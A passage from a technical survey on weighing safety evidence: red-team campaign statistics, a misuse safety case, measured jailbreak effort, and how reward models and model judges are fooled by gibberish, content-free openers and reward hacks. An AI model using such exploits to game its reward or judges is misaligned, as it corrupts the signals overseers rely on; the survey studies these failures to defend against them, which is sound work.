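| Campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits |
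| Campaign that succeeds equally against both | 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits |
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 bits |

A single clean campaign of the first type provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the last row. All three campaigns succeed against 90% of risky models, so a developer who reported only that figure would make them look equally good. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the procedure distinguishes risky models from acceptable ones. If testers can break into almost any system, including acceptable ones, their occasional failure to break into one is weak evidence that it is safe.

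How well a red-team campaign distinguishes flawed models from acceptable ones also depends on whether the testers use the kind of input that triggers the flaw. Suppose testers who only type messages succeed against 90% of models with a flaw that ordinary messages can trigger, but against only 12% of models with a flaw that only tool output can trigger. If they also succeed against 10% of acceptable models, a clean campaign, in which no attack succeeds, provides 3.17 bits of evidence against the first flaw and 0.03 against the second. Hiring more testers of the same kind would help very slowly, since it would take about 98 clean campaigns to reach 3.17 bits for the second flaw.

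To estimate q₁, a developer needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the flaw. The testers attack it in the same way as the model under test, preferably without knowing which is which. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the testers found nothing because the model was safe or because their method was weak. A claim that covers several kinds of input needs a control for each, because testing with a planted flaw that typed messages can trigger doesn't show whether the testers would notice one triggered by tool output.

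Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. A cautious estimate of discrimination needs only an upper limit on q₀. The real model may behave better when it detects a test, while the control does not. The measured q₁ would then be too high, and the clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Each adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has followed one line of attack, so the hundred results are not independent. A new trial requires a different person, or the same software with a different random seed, to start with nothing carried over from earlier trials. Twenty experts who share notes throughout an exercise may produce much less evidence than twenty independent trials would. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely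 to misuse the method by counting messages as trials.

### A form for reporting a clean result

Kaur also proposes a reporting template for each combination of model and harm. The table shows the template's main fields, filled in for an invented test of a coding agent.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | The agent discloses a private file to an outsider who can message it |
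| Procedure and unit of counting | Adaptive campaign by one tester over two days, counted as one trial |
| Result | No successes in 3 independent campaigns |
| Success against a risky model | 18 of 20 campaigns against a copy with a planted flaw |
| Success against an acceptable model | At most 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | (0.1 / 0.9)³ = 1/729 |
| Threshold set in advance | 1/100, because a disclosure would cost 100 times as much as a delay |
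| Inputs covered | Typed messages, but no tool output or messages from other agents |
| Other wordings and unfamiliar kinds of attack | Not measured |
| Very rare failures | The design cannot rule them out |

The result appears to pass the threshold easily, but 20 control campaigns give only a rough estimate of q₁. For 18 out of 20, the 95% interval is 68% to 99%. At the lower end, the likelihood ratio is about 1/23, which misses the threshold. The developer should run more control campaigns or more campaigns against the agent before making the claim.

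Most of these fields take little extra work to fill in, apart from the control campaigns. But in a preliminary review of nine published documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how independent the trials were.

### A published safety case for misuse

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the safeguards keep this risk below a set threshold. The case requires an estimate of how much time the safeguards would add to an attack, but it doesn't require testers to find every weakness.

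The developer asks experts to compile a representative set of harmful requests. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered in a given time. If a tester does something that would get a real user's account banned, the developer adds the time it would take to obtain a new account. The developer then combines these results with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist and how their chance of causing harm grows as they work.

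Let r be the number of requests a novice needs, Q the number the novice would make per day, and E(r) the extra days the safeguards cost. The model of risk then assumes:

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can get three a day from an unprotected model, which takes 20 days. If safeguards add 100 days, the same progress takes 120. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only 2% for 120, the safeguards reduce the number who get that far by a factor of 25.

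The case assumes that testers are on average more competent than novices, have at least as many resources, and are properly motivated. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires testers with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them well for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. Testers may send any input, use other AI models, and buy methods real attackers could buy. They can also choose the easiest requests first, an advantage a real attacker with a particular goal would lack.

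The rules let testers send any input, not only human-written text. But the case doesn't require automated search, so a team of experts could satisfy every condition while working entirely by hand. If a novice can download search software and spend $30,000 running it, comparing the testers' skill with the novice's is no longer the right comparison. The developer needs to know whether the testers used tools at least as good and spent at least as much running them.

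Automated search also complicates using time to measure effort. An overnight search takes little of an attacker's time, but the computing power may be expensive. The risk model assumes that the AI assistant affects risk only through time, so a developer who records only testers' working hours could misjudge both the cost of a search and who can afford one. Account bans slow a search that queries the protected system, but not one run on another model.

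The case also includes a defence against attacks that testers miss before release. Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing throughout deployment, patch weaknesses every 24 hours, and correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In their example simulation, a method that completely defeats the safeguards suddenly appears. Risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough.

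This defence could work even if a search found something that no tester anticipated. But it depends on the harm taking weeks or months of work, and it assumes the new method doesn't change how many people try. A widely shared search tool might attract many more attackers. It might also produce new inputs faster than the developer can patch old ones, and the developer would then have to restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that take only a few requests or a few days as an open problem, and say that the inputs to their risk model are highly uncertain.

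The case can therefore hold up against automated search if the testers run the best search a novice's budget can buy and repeat it whenever better tools appear. The developer would have to record money and machine time as well as working hours. Without these changes, the claim that the testers set a conservative limit on what novices can do is unproven for optimized inputs.

### Measured effort as an alternative to coverage

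The best reply to doubts about coverage is that a developer need only show that getting past the safeguards costs more than the relevant attackers are willing to spend. Testers can measure this cost, unlike complete coverage, and the developer can compare it with an attacker's budget.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows why it is useful to measure how long testers need to bypass a system's safeguards. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, so recording only passes and failures would have shown no progress. But an expert needed 10 minutes to bypass one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. Part of the difference arose because the testers could use a publicly known weakness on the first system but had to develop a new method for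 the second. If someone publishes that method, later attackers will need less time.

Other evaluators measure effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for ways to make them reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. $300 is 1% of the novice's maximum budget in the safety case. A dollar figure can include both people's time and computing, so it measures effort better than working hours do when attackers use automated search.

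If an expert gets past the safeguards in seven hours, that shows an attack can succeed in seven hours, but someone else might find a faster way. A developer who wants to claim that an attack would take at least seven hours needs evidence that the testers were at least as skilled as the attackers and used tools at least as good. This requirement repeats the first premise of the coverage argument and part of the second. Positive controls also help here, because they show how long the same testers take to find a flaw that is known to exist.

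An effort figure also applies only to the system and type of harm the testers examined. AISI found that safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than those against other harms, even within the same model. The figure can also go out of date quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every harmful cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier one.

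The measured effort needed to find a harmful input matters only if someone has to search for it. A tool result can accidentally make an agent delete the wrong files without anyone searching for it, and the same result may recur every day. A seven-hour or $30,000 barrier to attackers doesn't protect against such inputs, so the developer needs failure rates from samples of the tool output and agent messages that the system receives.

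## Checking reward models and model judges

Training a chatbot against a reward model amounts to a search for high-scoring text, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Developers therefore run this search as a normal part of training, while attackers have to set one up separately. Anyone who relies on this training is claiming that a higher score still means a better answer on the text it produces, but nearly all the evidence for that claim comes from readable answers.

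### How training becomes a search

Let R(x, y) be the score that a reward model gives to an answer y to a prompt x. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard loss for learning from compared pairs, which training makes as small as possible:

loss = −average of log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into a probability. When the two answers score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the pair's contribution falls to 0.13.

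A reward model's training loss depends only on the answers in its comparison pairs. Its score for any other string is a by-product of what it learned from readable text.

Researchers often call the model that learns from these scores the policy. It writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Here Q is the source of the compared pairs and P is the policy's answers. Training moves P towards any region where the reward model's scores are too high. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that also searches for high scores. It leaves the policy unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of n answers, so a larger n means more searching.

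Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem by accident. In one training run, a model judge (a language model that grades answers) compared the policy's answers with reference answers and rewarded those it marked correct. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge kept marking them correct, so training had produced optimized inputs without an attacker.

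Ordinary training still finds a reward model's errors less reliably than a dedicated attack does. Bukharin and colleagues tested three leading reward models. They trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, separately trained an attack model to exploit the reward model, and had people judge the answers. In 18% to 24% of comparisons, the reward model scored the over-trained policy's answer higher although people thought it was worse. For the attack model, the figure was 79% to 100%. Each percentage comes from about 50 comparisons, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large.

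### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The attack model of Bukharin and colleagues mostly wrote readable text. Zhang and colleagues removed that restriction by using software to swap each token in their attack model's answer for another, according to a fixed table, before the reward model scores it. Even a fluent answer therefore reaches the reward model as gibberish, so the search starts outside normal language. The attack model is trained using only the scores, which are also available in ordinary training.

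The experiments used two tables. One maps each of the attack model's token numbers to the token with that number in a different model's vocabulary, and the other randomly shuffles a single vocabulary. The attack model trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat and wrote eight answers to each of 100 new prompts. The targets were two versions of the Skywork reward model, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2.

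| Answers scored | Llama version, mean score | Llama version, share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen version, mean score | Qwen version, share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Searched, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Searched, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

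A person could not find a hidden message in the winning answers. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attack model produced repeated programming terms mixed with scraps of several languages. The Llama version gave this text a score of +43.75, compared with +30.63 for GPT-5's story.

In the random control, the reward model gave random strings low scores, so it does not overrate everything unfamiliar. Adding random strings to the training pairs and marking them as bad would therefore probably help little. In a second control, answers passed through the shuffled vocabulary before any training also scored low, averaging −18.15, and only 9 of 800 beat GPT-5's answer. The search raised the average by about 62 points with the same shuffled vocabulary, so it must have found particular patterns that the reward model overrates.

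This also shows how little a test on random gibberish can establish. None of the 800 random strings beat GPT-5's answer on the Llama version, which puts the failure rate on random strings below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. That bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to strings found by a search.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the answers found by search and scored what remained, using the Llama version and the other model's vocabulary. The shortest pieces scored below zero. The average score was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens but above +30 at the full 2,048, so an evaluator who scored only the beginning of each answer would have missed the failure.

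The experiment doesn't show that a limit of 1,792 tokens makes the reward model safe. The search received scores only for complete answers, so it wasn't optimizing the shorter pieces to score well. A search with a lower limit might find shorter strings that work. Cutting an answer also removes its ending, and the experiment can't separate the effect of losing the ending from the effect of reducing the length.

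The experiment is a poor guide to what ordinary training will produce, for two reasons. A normal policy has no swapped vocabulary, so it starts out writing prose and would have to drift very far to reach these strings. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the penalty that most developers use to limit such drift. Their result shows that a top-ranked reward model does not always give gibberish low scores, but whether a policy would ever produce such gibberish depends mainly on the penalty.

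### What the penalty for drifting limits

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that compared evil twins with their originals, but now between the policy π and the starting model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y written by π

If a policy always gives one answer that the starting model gave once in a million times, its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The developer trains the policy to maximize the average R(y) minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

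This objective has an exact optimum, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for a gibberish answer g by the one for a good answer h gives their relative frequency after training:

π\*(g) / π\*(h) = π₀(g) / π₀(h) × e^((R(g) − R(h))/β)

The starting model's low probability of writing gibberish therefore counteracts the gibberish's higher score, which exceeded that of good answers by up to 26.3 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model is e^1000 times less likely to write any such gibberish than a good answer. The two effects balance when 26.3/β = 1,000, at a β of about 0.026. At β = 0.03, gibberish remains less probable than a good answer by a factor of about e^123. At β = 0.02, it is more probable by a factor of about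 e^315. A small decrease in β around the balance point can therefore take the protection from close to total to absent. In practice, training stops well before the optimum, and the model may never produce the gibberish during training.

When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. *Wrong the Same Way* applies this to tasks with a simple pass mark, where a hack (an answer that passes without doing the task) earns exactly as much as a real solution. If hacks make up 30% of the starting model's passing answers to a prompt, the penalty keeps that share at 30% at the optimum.

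A developer who measures the policy's total drift, K, can also limit how common a fault has become. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a low K guarantees a low rate of hacks only if the starting model's rate was also low. To see why, let q be the starting model's probability of the fault and p the policy's. Sorting answers into "fault" and "no fault" can't increase the KL divergence, so:

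K ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ p log(1/q) − log 2

Rearranging gives p ≤ (K + 0.69) / log(1/q). With a drift of K = 10 nats and gibberish that starts at a probability of q = e^−1000, the policy can write gibberish at most 1.1% of the time. But if the starting model already flatters the user in 1% of its answers, the policy can flatter them in every answer with a drift of only 4.6 nats. The penalty therefore protects well against text that nobody would write, but poorly against ordinary faults such as flattery.

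### How quality rises and then falls

Even with limited drift, a policy can get worse while its score improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this early on in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used the score from one large "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and recorded the policy's gold score.

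At first the gold score rose along with the small model's score. Later it fell, although the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline.

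Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The linking assumption has then failed, even though the answers are still readable.

In these experiments, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The gold scores also came from a model, whose own errors don't appear in the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

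Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve, in which quality grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers follows a normal curve with standard deviation s. A standard inequality then limits the policy's average gain for every positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + t × s²/2

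The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, which gives gain ≤ s × √(2K). A policy with a drift of 8 nats can therefore improve by at most four standard deviations, however good the reward model is.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain that depends on the data. With M comparisons, of which a share p concerns answers relevant to the prompt, the gain is at most s × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). They conclude that the permitted drift should grow roughly with log(pM). Ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift, and if a developer allows more than that, they risk optimizing for the reward model's errors.

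To test the predicted link to data, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels were clean, and about 95% when noise had changed a third of them, at least for the two smaller models. For the smallest model, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that peak gain grows slowly with data than that the exact formula is right. The labels again came from a model instead of people.

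### Errors with heavy tails

The inequality behind s × √(2K) also applies to the reward model's error, the amount by which its score exceeds the true quality. If the error follows a normal curve with standard deviation e on the starting model's answers, the policy can raise the average error by at most e × √(2K). This bound fails if very large errors are too common.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A heavy tail means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows.

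For example, suppose that an error larger than x occurs in 1 in x³ of the starting model's answers. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises this to 1 in 100 increases its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million are far rarer, but raising them to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points and requires a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.0003 nats could add at most about 0.02 points. A policy that exploits these rare, large errors still gives ordinary answers nearly all the time, so its average quality barely changes while its average score can rise by any amount.

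Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but they think training will more often produce other ones.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. This is hard to reconcile with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, unless errors and quality were not independent there. Kwa and colleagues think they were not, because answers with large errors may also have features that make them worse. Light tails alone are therefore not enough to make a high score trustworthy.

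They examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 random strings looked light-tailed on one reward model and were ambiguous on the other. They also searched for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens. If the chat model used the best of these in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average score by only 0.026 points. Picking the best of its ordinary answers would raise the average score far more for the same increase in KL divergence.

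Zhang and colleagues' later result makes this less reassuring, because a stronger search against a newer reward model found gibberish that scored far above good answers. It doesn't prove that the tail is heavy, because that also depends on how improbable the gibberish is under an ordinary starting model, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. A developer can measure this by adding up the starting model's log-probabilities for the tokens in each string the search found, then comparing the total with the string's score lead divided by β.

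One partial remedy is to cap the score. Kwa and colleagues point out that a capped score can't have a heavy tail, although the cap can also hide real differences in quality. Another, used in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of higher order, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. When the researchers gave the scores an artificially heavy tail, true quality rose and then fell under the KL penalty, while the Rényi penalty kept scores and true quality more closely aligned. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often real reward models have them.

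### Which claims hold with the penalty on

The penalty's effect also depends on the model it keeps the policy close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the penalty produces a nearly optimal policy only if the starting model or reward model is good enough, and that weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit errors in the reward. The table applies these results to claims a developer might make about a trained policy.

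| Claim | With the penalty on |
|---|---|
| The policy rarely writes text that the starting model almost never wrote | Holds if the measured drift is small compared with log(1/q) |
| Faults that the starting model already had remain rare | Doesn't follow, because a few nats can make a 1% fault universal |
| The reward model's average overestimate stays small | Holds if errors are light-tailed and drift is low |
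| A policy with a higher score gives better answers | Needs further assumptions, such as light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, and has failed in experiments |
| The reward model gives gibberish low scores | False for the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the penalty changes the policy and not the reward model |

The penalty also doesn't protect a reward model or judge that scores answers from someone else's system, as on a public leaderboard, because whoever submits the answers can search as hard as they like for ones that score well.

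### Rewording and trivial answers

Reward models also fail on text that nobody optimized against them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the answer pairs in the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. Others are more contrived, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text or a comment reading "bad" after each line of both programs in a pair. The researchers chose the changes by hand and didn't tune them to any model.

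All ten leading reward models lost accuracy, and some changes pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. In the original test's maths problems, every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score had measured whether the models recognised the box.

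The changes also altered the ranking of the reward models. Of the seven that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark rank may not get the best one for slightly different text. A language model wrote the paraphrases, with no guarantee that they kept the original meaning, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to flaws in the test.

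Model judges have an even simpler weakness, which is that they sometimes accept answers with no content. After their failed training run, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten such answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". Each judge also received the question and the correct answer, and had to decide whether the response matched. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers, averaged over five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one answer on any one set. It also gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

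| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty answers more than four times as often. Agreement on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge handles an answer that no honest respondent would give. These judges are all old now, and current ones may have quite different rates. The check takes little enough compute to run on any judge before using it in training or in a safety evaluation.

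Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five did not reliably help. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better for arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, its rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see those questions to grade the answers properly. Perhaps a judge that sees an easy question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the response without checking it. This would also fit the finding that the largest Qwen judges were more vulnerable than the mid-sized ones.

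### Repairs and what they have been shown to fix

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by adding training examples. They took 20,000 questions, had a model write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. They added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained Master-RM-7B on the combined set. None of the added sentences matched the ten test strings, so the near-zero rates show that the repair generalizes to similar openers.

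The fairest comparison is with Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and used only the 160,000 ordinary examples. It accepted 1.1% of empty answers on average, so most of the improvement over general-purpose judges came from training the model as a judge. The extra data reduced that average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues did not test phrases at the end of an answer, but suggest doing so in future work.

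Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and a paraphrase of it, ỹ. If people gave the answer a rating of r, the loss for each example is:

(R(x, y) − r)² + 10 × (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The second term penalizes any difference between the two scores. The table compares this model with one trained in the usual way, averaging over all the changes in reWordBench.

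| Type of prompt | Usual training: original accuracy | Usual training: after changes | Paraphrase training: original accuracy | Paraphrase training: after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

For chat and reasoning, the repaired model is more accurate on changed text, even though paraphrases were the only changes in its training data and most of the changes tested are of other kinds. For safety prompts, its accuracy falls by 5.8 points instead of 9.2, but only because it starts lower, and it is less accurate than the ordinary model on both the original and the changed text. Reports that measure robustness as a drop in accuracy should therefore give the accuracy too. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models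 to choose the best of 64 answers, or to train on the answers chosen, a model judge preferred the results from the repaired one in up to 59% of cases.

Adversarial training searches for a reward model's failures and adds them to the model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues rewarded an attack model for writing answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. The attacks showed that one target overrated answers that just repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Each successful attack became the rejected answer in a new training pair, and an ordinary answer became the preferred one, so nobody had to label the pair.

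The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs, retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the process once. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, and the model's accuracy on RewardBench was 83.99%, compared with 83.29% for ordinary training. In their synthetic test, however, the best quality that a policy reached rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality held up for longer. The method took about three times the computing time, and adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

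This method depends on disagreement between reward models, so it misses any answer that both overrate. The same limit applies to pessimistic scoring, which lowers an answer's score when the reward model is unsure of it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives one such rule:

pessimistic score = −c × log(average of e^(−R/c))

The average is over the possible scores under the reward model, and a smaller c means more caution. If two reward models score an answer 10 and 0, the ordinary average is 5, but with c = 1 the pessimistic score is about 0.7. An answer that both models score 4 has a pessimistic score of 4, so it ranks higher.

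Evidence from Bukharin and colleagues suggests that such rules will help mainly with strange text. On ordinary answers, the disagreement between two reward models barely correlated with true quality (−0.05), so subtracting it would mostly add noise. On the attack model's answers, the correlation was −0.70. Attacks also rarely transferred from one leading reward model to another, which is a reason to combine models with different weaknesses instead of copies trained from different random starts.

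No published results test these repairs against the fully unreadable strings that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training on such strings as a next step. Bukharin and colleagues report that their attack stopped working, but this result covers only that attack and its search budget. A developer who has repaired a reward model should therefore run a different kind of search against it before claiming that it is robust. People should also rate fresh samples of the policy's answers at regular intervals during training. If the reward model's score rises while human ratings fall, the reward model has a failure that earlier searches missed.

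## Checking interpretability findings and probes

Evaluations and reward scores show how a model behaves on particular inputs. Interpretability research tries to explain why, which could support a mechanism claim. But researchers find a model's internal signals by running mostly human-written text through it. The linking assumption is that a signal means the same thing on deployment inputs as it does on that text.

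### Where the text enters

Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features by finding the passages in a text collection that activate each one most and looking for what those passages share, often with a language model's help. If a feature responds most strongly to something the collection lacks, such as corrupted log entries, its name won't cover that.

Researchers also trace circuits, which are sets of model components that together perform a task, using prompts that isolate the task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the usual method, activation patching, with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers copy one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

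A probe learns from labelled examples, so someone has to decide in advance what harmful and harmless inputs look like.

### What a low reconstruction error promises

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, give the standard form of a sparse autoencoder:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

x is the model's activation for one token, z lists the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce the loss. Using a feature at strength 2 adds 2λ to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 2λ. A common variant, TopK, drops this penalty and allows a fixed number of active features per token.

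Training minimizes the average loss over the training text, so a low reconstruction error shows only that the features rebuild activations well on average for text of that kind. If the average squared error is E and some type of text makes up a share s of the tokens, the average error on that type can be as high as E/s. For example, if machine logs are 1 in 1,000 tokens, their average error could be 1,000 times the overall figure. The overall figure sets no limit on the error for a type of text that never occurs in training.

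An evaluator can partly close this gap by running logs or tool output through the model and measuring the error. But even a low error on the right inputs doesn't show that the model uses those features. The 2026 paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data, which would normally seem reasonably good, but one of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four designs had limited success.

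The percentage of variation explained can also hide a large error. In some models, nearly all the variation in activations lies along a single direction, which an autoencoder rebuilds almost perfectly. If that direction accounts for a share w of the variation, then:

unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Most of the information about the text should be outside that direction.

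Features can also change from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only 30% of the features in one large autoencoder recurred when training started from a different random seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to GPT-2's predictions had no match in another run. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. If a safety claim depends on one named feature, that feature should at least recur in a second training run.

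### Names that change with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the label given to a neuron (a single number in a layer's output) can depend heavily on the texts used to choose it. They took one neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found the sentences that activated it most in different collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked what particular songs mean. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they showed characters taking objects out of coats and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but misleading label.

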